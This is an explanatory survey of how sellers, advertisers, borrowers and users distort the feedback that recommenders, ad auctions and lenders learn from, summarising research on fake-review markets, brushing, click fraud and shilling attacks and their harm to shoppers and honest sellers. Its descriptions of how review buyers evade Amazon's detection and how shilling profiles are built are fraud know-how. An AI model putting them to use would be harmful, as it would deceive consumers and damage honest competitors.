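# Strategic manipulation of feedback in deployed learning systems, and its effect on recommendation and lending

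## What is feedback, and who gains by distorting it?

Online shops, advertising companies and lenders leave many routine choices to software that learns from results. A shop's system decides which of several hundred kettles to put at the top of the page, and the purchases and reviews that follow help determine the next day's order. *Feedback* is the data a learning system observes after it acts and then learns from, such as a rating, a click, a purchase or a loan repayment. Some of the people who produce feedback have a stake in the system's next decision, so they have a reason to falsify it. *Strategic manipulation* means distorting the data a system learns from in order to gain from its later decisions.

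### The feedback loop

The system acts, observes what happens, updates its estimates and acts again. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) breaks this loop into steps. The system takes measurable facts about a person or an item, predicts an outcome from them and makes a decision, usually by comparing the prediction with a threshold. Once the outcome is known, it becomes part of the data the operator uses to retrain the system.

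In an online shop, the action is a ranking of products. Amazon chooses featured search results partly by how often customers bought an item, along with factors such as price, availability and delivery speed, according to its help page *Searching and Browsing for Items*. Shoppers can also sort results by recent sales or by average review, which accounts for the number of reviews as well as the star ratings. Each purchase can therefore affect the results the next shopper sees. Purchases also affect personal recommendations. In a compliance report under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, Amazon (2026) listed orders, pages viewed, searches and returns among the data it uses to personalise its store.

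Google holds a new auction for advertising space on its search pages with every search. The outcome depends on both the bid and the quality of the advertisement, and Google's *About Ad Rank* lists the expected click-through rate as one measure of quality. The click-through rate is the share of an advertisement's showings that people click, so five clicks on a hundred showings make 5 percent. Google's *Clickthrough rate (CTR)* explains that an advertisement's past rate contributes to its expected rate. Google takes the advertisement's position into account when it judges past performance, since a prominent place can draw clicks by itself. In the company's simplified example, an advertisement needs a score of 40 to appear above the search results, so an advertiser with 50 appears there and one with 30 appears further down the page.

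*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes Monedo, a financial technology company that made small loans in Spain. Its data held 2,409 facts about each application. A lender of this sort predicts the chance of default, approves or refuses the loan, and then waits to see whether approved customers repay. In Monedo's data, a loan counted as bad if the customer fell behind for at least three consecutive months. A click arrives within seconds, but a lender may grant many more loans before it finds out that its records were misleading.

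Even honest feedback depends partly on the system's own decisions. Pagan and colleagues give the example of a lender that considers an applicant risky and charges a higher interest rate, which itself makes default more likely. Likewise, an item at the top of a search page tends to sell better because of its position. A seller who uses false sales to get an item to the top can then collect genuine sales, which enter the same record as the false ones.

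### Features and feedback

A *feature* is information available to the system before a decision, such as an applicant's income or the price of a kettle. Feedback comes after the decision. Falsifying a feature mainly affects the decision in one case, whereas false feedback can change the rule the system applies to later cases, including other people's.

Pagan and colleagues describe a loan applicant who opens several credit lines to improve the figures a lender looks at, without becoming any more able to repay. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects change their observable features in response to the rule, as this applicant does. Pagan and colleagues surveyed 24 papers on feedback loops, many of them about fairness. Strategic behaviour appeared in the papers' models of features and of people's underlying characteristics, but not in their models of outcomes or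 of how decisions select the training data. These papers therefore contain detailed work on gamed features but almost none on gamed feedback.

Feedback and features are easy to confuse because one record can be both. When a borrower repays a loan, the repayment is feedback for the lender who granted it, and it also raises the credit score that the next lender will use as a feature. Similarly, a seller's sales are feedback for the shop's ranking, and a lender may also consider them. Amazon tells sellers in its *Guide to small business loans and other types of financing* that eligibility for offers from its partner lenders might depend on sales history, and advises them to earn excellent customer feedback and keep sales growing steadily. This advice is general and gives no weights, and it does not establish that a better rating alone brings a loan offer, but it shows how a record that sellers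 have reason to inflate for one purpose can reach a lender.

Shopify, which hosts online shops and offers them funding, links the two roles more closely. Its underwriting model uses machine learning to analyse a merchant's sales, disputes and customer engagement. The merchant then repays with a fixed percentage of daily sales. Sales are therefore a feature in the lending decision and also determine the repayments that the lender later observes.

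Merchants benefit from making their sales look larger before the offer, but afterwards a merchant short of cash might prefer them to look smaller, because payments are a share of sales. In Amazon's example of a similar arrangement, a 9 percent payment rate on $1,000 of sales over two weeks produces a payment of $90. Taking half of those orders through another channel would halve the payment. Shopify's minimum payments and 18-month limit leave less room for this.

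### Three ways of learning from incomplete feedback

A shop doesn't know what every customer thinks of every product, and a lender doesn't know how every applicant would have handled a loan. The effect a false entry can have depends on how the system fills these gaps.

*Collaborative filtering* recommends items to a person based on ratings or purchases by people with similar records. The data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and nearly all of it is blank. The system fills in the blanks by finding patterns across rows. If two readers liked the same ten novels and one of them also liked an eleventh, the system will probably recommend the eleventh to the other. Each user's ratings therefore affect what strangers are recommended. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, show in a mathematical model that a system with too few ratings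 from a minority can miss its tastes entirely and recommend whatever the majority likes. In a *shilling attack*, somebody exploits the dependence on other users' data by adding false profiles so that the system promotes or demotes chosen items.

A *bandit algorithm* repeatedly picks one of several options, called *arms*, and sees feedback only for the one it picked. It has to balance trying options against using the best so far, and its *regret* is the total value it loses by not always picking the truly best option. *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) gives the example of a site like Yelp that recommends one restaurant to each user. If the site always chose the restaurant with the best average rating so far, it might never discover that a newcomer is better. One common method therefore adds to each average a bonus that shrinks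 as the restaurant collects more ratings. A false rating moves the average most when a restaurant has few true ones.

A bandit algorithm gets some feedback from every choice, but a lender gets none when it refuses an applicant, because it sees repayment only on the loans it grants. This is called *one-sided feedback*, or selective labels in computer science, as in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026). At the lender Monedo, 39 percent of the loans accepted in the normal way went bad. The company also approved 1,967 applications at random, including some from people it would ordinarily have refused, and 66 percent of those went bad. Judging all applicants by the normally accepted loans would therefore have been far too optimistic. More records of the same kind do not correct this error. Suppose a lender has seen outcomes for a quarter of a group of applicants who look identical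 on paper, and half of that quarter repaid. The forecast that everyone repays is then wrong for an eighth of the group if all the unseen applicants would have repaid, and for seven eighths if none would. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses a case with these proportions to show that historical records alone are not enough to determine which of two predictors is better.

A lender that approves a loan based on inflated figures therefore eventually sees whether the borrower repays or defaults. But when it rejects a sound borrower because of a false report, it never sees the repayment that would have exposed the mistake.

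### Who distorts feedback, and why

Manipulators differ first in whose records they can distort. Sellers mostly distort their own. A *fake review* passes for an independent customer's opinion but was bought, invented or posted by an interested party. Sellers can buy such reviews in an organised market. *Brushing* means placing fake orders with a seller to inflate its sales record and reputation. Banks can distort their customers' records through a *credit registry*, a shared database in which lenders report borrowers' debts, ratings and repayment. The table sets out the incentives for manipulation, which are not evidence of how often anyone acts on them.

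| Actor | What it can alter | What that costs | What it can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Its own reviews, ratings and sales count | Fees for reviews or fake orders, discounts, the risk of losing its account | A higher ranking and more sales; possibly a better loan offer |
| Competitor | A rival's reviews; clicks on a rival's advertisements, or showings of them | Labour or software, the risk of penalties | The rival's customers or advertising slot |
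| Publisher with income per click | Clicks on the advertisements on its own site | Very little per click; the loss of its advertising account if the platform notices | Payment for each click that gets through |
| Borrower | Features before the loan, such as credit lines or sales; after it, the sales on which repayments depend | Fees and interest, or the trouble of moving sales elsewhere; a debt it may be unable to carry | Approval, a larger loan, a lower rate, slower repayment |
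| Loan officer | Facts and judgements that the officer enters about an applicant | Effort, and the risk of discipline when loans fail | Bonuses for loans granted |
| Rival bank | Ratings and debts that it reports to a credit registry | Penalties if a supervisor finds out, and less trust from other banks | A good customer whom other banks do not court |

Feng and colleagues include discounts among the ways sellers manipulate feedback. A restaurant gives away dishes, or an Amazon seller hands out coupons, in the hope of better ratings. This is the mildest case and arguably ordinary business, since the diner who got a free dessert really did have a good evening. It counts as manipulation in their model because the rating no longer reflects the restaurant's underlying quality. Each arm in the model has a limited budget because a restaurant can afford to give away only so many desserts.

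Google's *Invalid clicks* covers clicks on advertisements that people make to run up an advertiser's costs, as well as clicks that raise the income of the website showing the advertisement. Google's *About invalid traffic* also describes fake showings that lower an advertiser's click-through rate. If Google failed to filter them out, 100 fake showings without a click would cut a rate of 5 percent (5 clicks in 100 showings) to 2.5 percent (5 in 200).

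Publishers, the website owners who host advertisements, fit the definition of strategic manipulation only loosely. A publisher that clicks the advertisements on its own site wants the payment and does not need the system to learn anything from the click, but the false click can still contaminate the record. Because clicking takes almost no effort, something else has to deter it. Google's *Prevent invalid clicks and impressions* warns that the company may disable the account of a publisher that appears to be clicking its own advertisements.

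Unlike everyone else in the table, loan officers and banks write part of the record themselves. An officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans granted has a reason to describe a doubtful applicant generously. A bank may instead have a reason to report a reliable customer as a mediocre risk, because competitors are then less likely to make that customer an offer. Since feedback is one-sided, competitors that make no offer will not discover their error.

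### Error, sabotage and protest

Plenty of false feedback involves no manipulation. Google gives the example of the second click of a double-click, which benefits nobody. Such accidents also do not adapt. When a shop changes its ranking rule, people keep double-clicking, but a seller who buys reviews looks for whatever will raise their ranking under the new rule.

An attacker who only wants to do damage also adapts, but with a different goal. In the model of Feng and colleagues, each arm tries to get the algorithm to pick it as often as possible, and can alter only its own results. A saboteur does not care about being picked and may use its whole budget to ruin the record of the best option. Feng and colleagues prove that several common bandit algorithms withstand self-interested arms with limited budgets, but the proof assumes that nobody can make the best option look worse. Strategy and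 sabotage are harder to separate in a real marketplace, where a seller who posts false one-star reviews of a competitor breaks that assumption and is just as self-interested as a seller who buys five-star reviews.

Users also coordinate to change what a system recommends, sometimes openly. Fedorova and colleagues study campaigns in which people like, watch or comment on material they believe a platform suppresses. In their survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 said they had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but the result suggests that the practice is not rare.

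The same researchers simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers record their books. They altered the histories of 80 percent of the readers who mainly liked the most popular titles, adding a niche book and older books by niche authors to each. A recommender trained on the altered data served the readers of those niche books significantly better, and its overall accuracy hardly changed.

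*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) proposes that users of music streaming services coordinate to make recommendations fairer to emerging artists. The method resembles a shilling attack, because in both cases people feed the system interactions that do not match their own tastes, and an artist who benefits gains listeners much as a seller gains buyers. Unlike shilling attackers, the campaigners are real users who act under their own accounts and say what they are doing, but a recommender cannot infer any of this from the interactions alone.

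## How are fake reviews bought, and whom do they harm?

Amazon labels a review "verified purchase" if the reviewer bought the product there, so sellers who want false praise with this label recruit real customers. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) studied this recruitment in *The Market for Fake Reviews*. Their research assistants joined the private Facebook groups where sellers look for reviewers, noted which products the sellers were promoting, and tracked those products on Amazon.

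### A purchase with a refund

A seller posts a photograph of the product in the group and asks for reviews. An interested member replies in a private message. To avoid Amazon's detection software, the seller gives the reviewer search words for finding the product instead of a link to its page. The reviewer buys it at the normal price and posts a five-star review, ideally a long one with photographs. Once the review is up, the seller refunds the price through PayPal, usually along with the sales tax and PayPal's fee. For about 15 percent of the products, the seller also offered a commission, which averaged $6.24. Sellers accepted only people in the United States who had an Amazon account and had written reviews before.

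Each deal adds a misleading rating and a misleading sale to Amazon's records. Money and goods do change hands, but the reviewer didn't choose the product on its merits. Reviewers often don't test the product or even open the box.

The seller's main cost in buying a fake review is the product. Gandhi and Hollenbeck (2023), in *The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews*, give the example of a product that sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. Amazon keeps 8 percent of the reviewer's payment, and the seller then refunds the whole price plus tax and fees. The seller spends about $19.40 in total, $15 on the product and $4.40 on everything else. A genuine sale earns $8, so the seller recovers the cost if the fake review brings in 2.4 extra sales.

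Anyone could find the groups by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". Between March and October 2020, He and colleagues found about 23 active groups on an average day, each with about 16,000 members and 568 requests a day from sellers. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them. The trade has probably had a lasting effect on Amazon's ratings, since *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) links about one in eight verified five-star reviews to apparent recruitment networks.

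In China, sellers could buy fake orders and good ratings together from specialised brushing markets. A worker places an order, the seller ships an empty parcel or nothing at all, and the worker confirms delivery and leaves a good rating. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation*, infiltrated five of these markets for two months. They counted more than 11,000 sellers, who posted at least 219,165 fake-purchase tasks, or roughly 20 each. The shopping platforms caught and penalised only 2.2 percent of these sellers, which helps explain why so many took the risk. The figure is more than a decade old, so it is a poor guide to enforcement today.

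### Which sellers buy reviews

He and colleagues found that few of the sellers who buy fake reviews were new sellers with no reviews or old ones with bad reviews. They collected a sample of about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020, telling their assistants to scroll through the groups and pick products without regard to type. Only 94 of the products were in their first month on Amazon when the seller began recruiting, and about 8 percent had no reviews. The median product had 45 reviews and a rating of 4.5 stars. Only 14 percent had fewer than four stars, compared with 19.5 percent of competing products.

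Some of these products may have had 4.5 stars because of earlier fake reviews. The researchers dated each campaign from the first Facebook post they could find, but a seller might have bought reviews before then or in another group. The products were also younger than their competitors, with a median age of five months, compared with 15 for the competitors, and their sales had usually been falling in the weeks before the campaign.

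Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands. A brand has more to lose from a scandal and depends less on reviews, since shoppers already know it. But brands might instead buy reviews through more private channels, which this method would miss.

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, found a similar pattern among restaurants in the Boston area. Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, uses software to filter out suspicious reviews, and the researchers treated the filtered reviews as fake. The software filtered about 16 percent of restaurant reviews. Restaurants had more suspicious five-star reviews when they had few reviews overall or had recently received bad ones. Chain restaurants had fewer, presumably because diners know what to expect from a chain without reading reviews.

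This approach uses Yelp's filter to measure fraud, but the filter can miss a skilful fake and flag an honest review by somebody who has just opened an account. If new restaurants attract many first-time reviewers, they will seem to cheat more even if they don't. Amazon's deletions show how large this problem could be. Amazon eventually deleted about 43 percent of the reviews of products whose sellers He and colleagues had seen recruiting reviewers, but it also deleted 23 percent of the reviews of products whose sellers they had not. Either many of those other sellers were buying reviews elsewhere, or Amazon deletes a lot of honest reviews.

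Luca and Zervas therefore checked their results against a second dataset of businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting trying to buy reviews. These businesses fitted the same general pattern. That makes it less likely that the filter alone created the pattern, though a sting only catches people who respond to it.

They also found that restaurants received more suspicious *bad* reviews when they faced more competition, which suggests sabotage by rivals. In a 2024 draft discussed below, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li calculate that on Amazon, a fake one-star review of a competitor earns far less than a fake five-star review of one's own product. The saboteur has to pay full price for the competitor's product, and some of the customers who are put off will buy from a third seller. Yelp reviewers don't need to buy a meal to post a review, so a saboteur there avoids the cost of a purchase.

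### What happened when sellers started and stopped

He and colleagues compared each product's record before and after its first Facebook post. The average rating of new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. Sales rose from about 16 to about 20 units a week. The products also moved up in Amazon's search results.

A simple before-and-after comparison overstates how much fake reviews raise sales. The reviewers' own purchases count as sales, and many sellers cut their prices and bought more advertising at the same time. Sales had also been falling beforehand, so they might have recovered somewhat anyway. In *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio call these results descriptive. For a causal estimate, they use a period in which Amazon temporarily changed its policy on deleting reviews. The sellers had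 no control over the timing, so the change helps separate the effect of the reviews from the effect of the discounts and advertising. On this basis, they report that manipulating ratings has a large causal effect on sales.

The effect didn't last. Half of the campaigns ended within six days, although a few long ones raised the average to 23. Within one or two weeks of a seller's last post, new reviews became fewer and worse, and sales fell. Ratings ended up significantly lower than when the campaign began, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70 percent.

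This is the best direct evidence that fake reviews hurt shoppers. Some of the one-star reviews may come from people angry at having been misled rather than people who got an unusually bad product, but in either case the product was worse than the rating had led them to expect.

Amazon did find many of the fake reviews, but too late to keep them from misleading customers. The median deleted review had been on the site for 53 days, and the average was over 100 days. A seller with a six-day campaign could therefore make sales from the reviews for weeks before Amazon deleted them. He et al. did not see Amazon remove the products or ban the sellers.

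### Misinformation and mistrust

Falling ratings show that some customers were disappointed, but they don't measure how much those customers lost or how fake reviews affected everyone else. Honest sellers can lose customers to dishonest ones, and shoppers who have heard about fake reviews may stop believing honest reviews. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) estimate these effects together in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, using the same kind of data on about 1,500 products whose sellers bought reviews, along with a survey of shoppers and a model of the market.

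They conclude that fake reviews make consumers worse off, shift sales from honest to dishonest sellers and ultimately harm Amazon as well. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, which summarises this latest version, sellers who buy reviews raise their prices and still sell 27.2 percent more units on average, while honest sellers cut their prices and sell 4.4 percent fewer. The detailed breakdown comes from a December 2024 draft with the same title, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), where these figures are 25.4 and 4.1 percent.

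In the model, a product's quality is the chance that a genuine customer has a five-star experience. Suppose a product pleases 40 percent of its customers, and half of its reviews are fake. Then 70 percent of its reviews will be positive, because all of the fake reviews and 40 percent of the genuine ones are positive. A product that pleases 64 percent of its customers and has no fake reviews will look worse. *Misinformation* is the effect of this inflated rating on shoppers who take it at face value.

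*Mistrust* is what happens when shoppers know that some ratings are false but not which ones. In a simplified version of the model, an honest product's rating R equals its true quality. Let p be the chance, in the shopper's eyes, that the seller of a product with this rating bought reviews, and let m be the average true quality of products that reached the rating that way. The shopper then expects a quality of

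p × m + (1 − p) × R

If a shopper sees a product rated 0.9 and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the rating is inflated and the true quality is 0.5, the shopper expects a quality of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. The shopper expects the same 0.74 from an honest product with a true quality of 0.9, even if nobody in its category has ever bought a review.

In a survey, 401 people each saw ten Amazon product pages and estimated how likely it was that the seller had bought reviews. The average answer was 42 percent for products whose sellers had bought reviews and 39 percent for the others, so people could hardly tell them apart. In a follow-up survey of 100 people, the chance to read the reviews didn't help. Those who read them gave average answers of 35.2 percent for products with bought reviews and 34.8 percent for the others.

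The survey paid people for accuracy, but its payment rule could reward a dishonest answer. Someone who put the chance that a seller had bought reviews at 40 percent earned 40 cents if the seller had and 60 cents if not. A person who believed the chance was 40 percent could expect to earn 52 cents by saying so, but 60 cents by answering zero. Most people seem to have ignored this and given a sensible number. But the estimate of mistrust rests on those numbers, so it is less secure than the estimate of misinformation.

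The researchers then estimated from weekly sales how strongly demand responds to price and expected quality, and simulated the market with and without fake reviews. In the simulation, sellers could change their prices, and lower sales in one week led to fewer genuine reviews and a worse search position later. The table shows the results from the 2024 draft as changes from a market with no fake reviews and full trust.

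| Situation | Sales of review buyers | Sales of honest sellers | Consumer welfare | Amazon's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews, but shoppers trust ratings | +27.6% | −2.6% | −0.79% | +0.7% |
| No fake reviews, but shoppers mistrust ratings | −3.0% | −1.5% | +0.15% | −1.7% |
| Fake reviews and mistrust | +25.4% | −4.1% | −0.68% | −1.0% |

Almost all the harm to consumers comes from misinformation. People who buy a bad product because of its rating lose the most, and people who would have bought it anyway pay more for it. The median seller that bought reviews charged 23 cents more than it would have without fake reviews, while the median honest seller charged 6 cents less. Customers who stayed with honest sellers' products therefore gained a little. On average, shoppers lost about 15 cents each. The draft's introduction gives 24 cents, but 15 fits its results.

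Mistrust on its own makes consumers slightly better off. Mistrustful shoppers do make mistakes, but mostly small ones, such as choosing a product that is nearly as good as the best. Meanwhile, good sellers can no longer rely on their ratings to justify higher prices and have to compete with cheaper products. As a result, honest sellers together lost more unit sales than the sellers who bought reviews gained, and they earned less on each remaining sale.

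The percentages look small partly because they are averages over everyone in the market, including people who never considered a manipulated product. But the researchers built each market around a product whose seller had bought reviews, so the results don't apply to parts of Amazon where no seller buys them. The model also treats the set of cheating sellers as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that stricter enforcement would drive some of them out, or that fake reviews discourage good sellers from entering the market.

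### Why quiet removal doesn't pay

Amazon takes a share of each sale, whether or not the seller is honest. It gains when shoppers overestimate products, because they buy more, and loses when they distrust ratings, because they buy less. In the simulation, Amazon does best when there are fake reviews and shoppers don't suspect them.

Amazon's actual position is closer to the last row of the table, with both fake reviews and mistrust. If it quietly deleted every fake review and shoppers remained as suspicious as before, it would move to the row above and lose about 0.8 percent of its revenue, because the inflated sales would disappear. If shoppers noticed the change and came to trust the ratings fully, Amazon would instead gain about 1 percent, entirely because of that added trust.

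Gandhi and colleagues point out that the platform's most profitable policy would be to advertise strict enforcement while removing only enough fake reviews to make the advertising credible. This result concerns incentives in a model and is not evidence that Amazon follows such a policy. The model covers only the short run and leaves out customers who shop elsewhere after several bad experiences.

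According to the text of the 2024 draft, Amazon loses a little revenue even if trust returns, but the table in the same draft contradicts this. The 2025 version concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, which agrees with the table. The finding about quiet removal is the same either way.

### A much larger loss in an experiment

*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) estimates that fake reviews cost consumers about 12 cents per dollar spent. Dividing total consumer loss by total sales in the 2024 draft by Gandhi and colleagues gives a loss of about 0.6 cents per dollar. Much of this twentyfold gap comes from the design of the experiment.

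Akesson and colleagues built an imitation of Amazon and asked 10,000 people in the United Kingdom to choose headphones, a dash-cam or a cordless vacuum cleaner. Each person saw five products at the same price and had to pick one, with a chance of winning it. The consumer organisation Which? had already tested the products and named one of the five a "Best Buy" and another a "Don't Buy", but participants didn't see these verdicts.

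With honest reviews, 10.5 percent of participants chose the Don't Buy product. When the researchers raised its rating to 4.8 stars, 16 percent did. When they also replaced its written reviews with fake ones, the share rose to 23 percent. In one group, the fake reviews included absurd ones, such as praise for a face cream and an admission that the seller had offered money, and 21.5 percent still chose the product.

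To estimate the cost of these mistakes, the researchers gave another 1,000 people full information about the products, including the test results, and asked for the most they would pay for each one. A random draw then set the price. Participants who won a lottery got the product only if their offer was above that price, so they had no reason to overstate or understate what they would pay. By this measure, inflated stars and fake text together lowered the average value of the chosen product from about £59 to about £52.

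People in this experiment valued the Best Buy headphones at almost £26 on average and the Don't Buy pair at £6.50, so a person who picked the wrong one lost three quarters of the value. The fake ratings added 1.43 stars on average, compared with 0.7 in the Amazon data. This partly explains why the share of people choosing the manipulated product rose by nearly 13 percentage points, while the review buyers' share of sales rose by about 3 points in the simulation of Amazon.

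Inflated stars alone cost about 5 of the 12 cents per dollar, and fake text added the other 7. Gandhi and colleagues model how shoppers respond to the rating and the number of reviews but not to the text. Their estimate may therefore be too low, especially since their survey suggests that people can't recognise fake text.

The experiment also didn't let participants buy nothing or honest sellers cut their prices in response, though both reduce the damage in a real market. The stakes were lower too, because most participants would never receive the product, and only 60 percent said they had spent as much time on the choice as they normally would. The 12 cents are best understood as the loss on a page where a nearly worthless product has been made to look excellent, and the 0.6 cents as an average over a larger and more ordinary set of purchases.

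People who distrusted reviews in general lost about 8 cents per dollar, and people who trusted them lost 13. Frequent Amazon users were more affected than occasional ones, perhaps because they spent less time on the task and relied more on ratings.

### Can fake reviews help buyers?

Some economists have argued that fake reviews can be harmless or even useful. The argument goes back to *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* (Dellarocas, 2006) and depends on sellers of good products buying more fake reviews than sellers of bad ones. They have reason to do so if the same improvement in rating brings more extra sales to a product that is already highly rated. For example, a rise from 3 to 3.5 stars might bring ten extra customers, while a rise from 4.5 to 5 might bring a hundred because it puts the product at the top of the search results. The fake reviews then inflate ratings,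 but the best products still rate highest, and by a wider margin. Shoppers who understand this can learn more from the ratings than they could without the fakes.

In a similar argument about advertising, the seller of a good product can afford to spend more on the first sale because people who try the product buy it again and recommend it. Fake reviews might likewise help a good new product get its first sales when it can't sell without reviews or get reviews without sales.

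Gandhi and colleagues, like He and colleagues, accept that demand on Amazon may well respond to ratings in the way Dellarocas assumes. But the sellers who bought reviews generally had worse products. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that these products pleased 41 percent of genuine customers on average, compared with 64 percent for products without bought reviews. The 41 percent figure may be too low, because the researchers labelled five-star reviews as fake and excluded them if they came from people who had praised several products with bought reviews. Some of those reviews may have been sincere. However, the one-star reviews in the earlier study also suggest that the products were worse, and they don't depend on this method.

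New products did worst. Among those that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, more than 20 percent of ratings were one-star two months after the seller stopped recruiting reviewers. This suggests that sellers were not using fake reviews to introduce good products, since genuine customers should have kept the ratings of good products up.

Costs help explain why the theory fails here. The $25 product that costs $15 to make needs 2.4 extra sales to pay for a fake review. In the same example, a better product that also sells for $25 but costs $20 to make earns $3 per sale and needs 8.1 extra sales. Good products' ratings also have less room to rise. One more five-star review lifts an average of 3 stars from ten reviews to about 3.2, but it barely moves an average of 4.6 from two hundred. In the simulations by Gandhi and colleagues, most review buyers recovered the cost of their first fake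 review within a few quarters, while only about half of honest sellers would have done so after two years.

Newer theories make weaker claims. Glazer, Herrera and Perry, in *Fake Persuasion*, show that fake reviews can sway the public, but that people still learn about a product's quality as long as some reviews are honest. The decline in ratings after a campaign is consistent with this. But the decline does little for customers who bought the product during the campaign, and most campaigns are short. Knapp, in *Fake reviews and naive consumers*, drops the assumption that everyone knows about fake reviews. In his model, fake reviews blend in with real ones and persuade people, and raising awareness has opposite effects on those who know about fake reviews and those who don't.

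Evidence from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, gives some support to the idea that good sellers will pay more for reviews. *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality* (Li, Tadelis and Zhou, 2020) studied a system in which sellers openly rewarded customers for leaving feedback. High-quality sellers were more likely to use it, and it made the market more efficient. Amazon has a comparable programme, Vine, which labels the reviews and doesn't let sellers choose the reviewers. Reviewers get the product free whether their verdict is good or bad. A seller with a poor product would be paying for bad reviews, so the offer mainly attracts sellers who expect good ones. In the Facebook groups, the refund depends on a five-star review, so sellers can count on good reviews however bad the product is.

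## How does false feedback change what is recommended?

A fake review misleads the shoppers who read it. A recommender also learns from its star rating, so the review can change what is recommended to people who never open the product's page.

### A prediction from four neighbours

Suppose a bookshop uses collaborative filtering to predict how Anna would rate a novel she hasn't read. The system looks for readers with records like hers, known as her *neighbours*. It compares the books that Anna and each neighbour have both rated and calculates a similarity, where 1 means identical tastes. It then averages the neighbours' ratings of the novel, giving more weight to the more similar ones. One neighbour has a similarity of 0.8 and gave the novel 2 stars. Another has a similarity of 0.6 and gave it 3. The prediction for Anna is

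(0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 3) ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) = 3.4 ÷ 1.4 = 2.43

Now the novel's author creates two false profiles, each with a similarity of 0.9 to Anna, and both give the novel 5 stars. The prediction becomes

(3.4 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.9 × 5) ÷ (1.4 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 12.4 ÷ 3.2 = 3.88

If the shop recommends everything with a prediction above 3.5, Anna will now see the novel. The two false profiles carry 56 percent of the weight because they match her record better than the real readers do. But the novel's public average may hardly change. If 200 people have rated it and the average is 2.5, two more five-star ratings raise it to 2.52.

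An attacker can change what is recommended to a user without knowing anything about that user. In a shilling attack, the attacker creates false profiles that rate a target item to promote it (a *push* attack) or demote it (a *nuke* attack). Each profile also rates other items, so that it resembles a real user. These other ratings are arbitrary in a random attack, and in an average attack each one equals the item's average rating. A bandwagon attack gives top ratings to very popular items, and a segment attack gives them to the favourites of a chosen group, such as readers of horror novels.

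Many recommenders use matrix completion, which finds a few broad patterns in the whole table of ratings and uses them to fill in the blanks, instead of comparing users one by one. Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024), in *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*, explain why false profiles can distort this method too. The usual procedure minimizes the sum of squared errors, so an error of three stars counts nine times as much as an error of one star, and a few extreme ratings can change the patterns a lot.

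Researchers often test such attacks by adding invented profiles to a public dataset. Archimbaud and colleagues, for example, add nuke attacks to MovieLens film ratings by 943 users. Real fraudsters may target their reviews less effectively. *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?* (2018) instead used Amazon and Yelp reviews suspected of being fraudulent, and found that removing them did not lower the recommender's prediction error in most of the four datasets.

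This result is a useful check on the simulations, but the labels were crude. On Amazon, the researchers counted anyone who had written a four- or five-star review that few voters found helpful as a spammer. Prediction error is also an average over many users and items, so it can stay the same even when a seller succeeds in getting one product shown to thousands of people.

### Recommendations after the fakes are gone

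Platforms usually delete the fake reviews they find. In *The Spillover Effect of Fraudulent Reviews on Product Recommendations*, Adamopoulos (2024) found through simulation that the harm to recommendations persisted long after the platform had detected and removed every fake review. On a platform without a recommender, deletion could be enough in the long run.

The feedback loop may explain this difference. A shop might show phone buyers whichever of two cases has sold better. Case A has sold 60 and case B 40. The seller of B adds 30 fake purchases, so B appears to have sold 70, and the shop starts recommending it. Over the next four weeks, B makes 60 genuine sales and A makes 20. The shop then discovers the fraud and deletes all 30 fake purchases. B still leads by 100 to 80 because the fake purchases got it recommended, which led to many of its genuine sales. The shop therefore keeps recommending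 B.

Adamopoulos examined how the effect varies with the cost of the fraud, the accuracy and speed of detection, and the quality of the products. The example shows why speed could matter. If the shop had deleted the fake purchases after one week, A would have been back in front by 65 to 55. Amazon often takes weeks to delete a fake review, which leaves time for genuine sales to build up.

Quality could matter because buyers may return a bad product or give it a low rating. A system that takes returns and ratings into account would eventually correct its recommendations, but one that only counts purchases would treat the disappointed customers' purchases as further evidence that people want the product.

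Adamopoulos also designed a simple correction for collaborative filtering and found that it reduced the lasting effect. In the phone-case example, a correction would have to discount some of B's genuine sales, which is harder to justify to a seller than deleting fake ones. Amazon evidently considers the problem worth studying, since Amazon Science's page *Panagiotis Adamopoulos* lists a 2024 research award for work on generative AI solutions to it. But the evidence for lasting harm comes from a simulation, and the size of the harm in a real shop could be quite different.

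Fake reviews can also persist because the platform never rechecks the reviews it has accepted. *ESPRS Slides*, a presentation on fake reviews, compares two ways of choosing which reviews to pass on to a recommender. A platform can judge each review once, when it arrives, and keep those that seem genuine, or it can store every review and judge all of them again in each round. In the mathematical model behind the slides, a fake reviewer can, under suitable conditions, steer the first kind of platform towards any mix of reviews, even if the platform makes the best possible judgement each time.

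### Fake one-star reviews in the App Store

Outside researchers can't add or remove fake reviews in a real store, so they have to study the fraud that the platform has found. In *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, Gu, Cao and Fang (2026) studied reviews that Apple had filtered out of its App Store in China. Their data covers all 40,570 apps that reached the top 1,500 between November 2018 and October 2019, with 58 million reviews.

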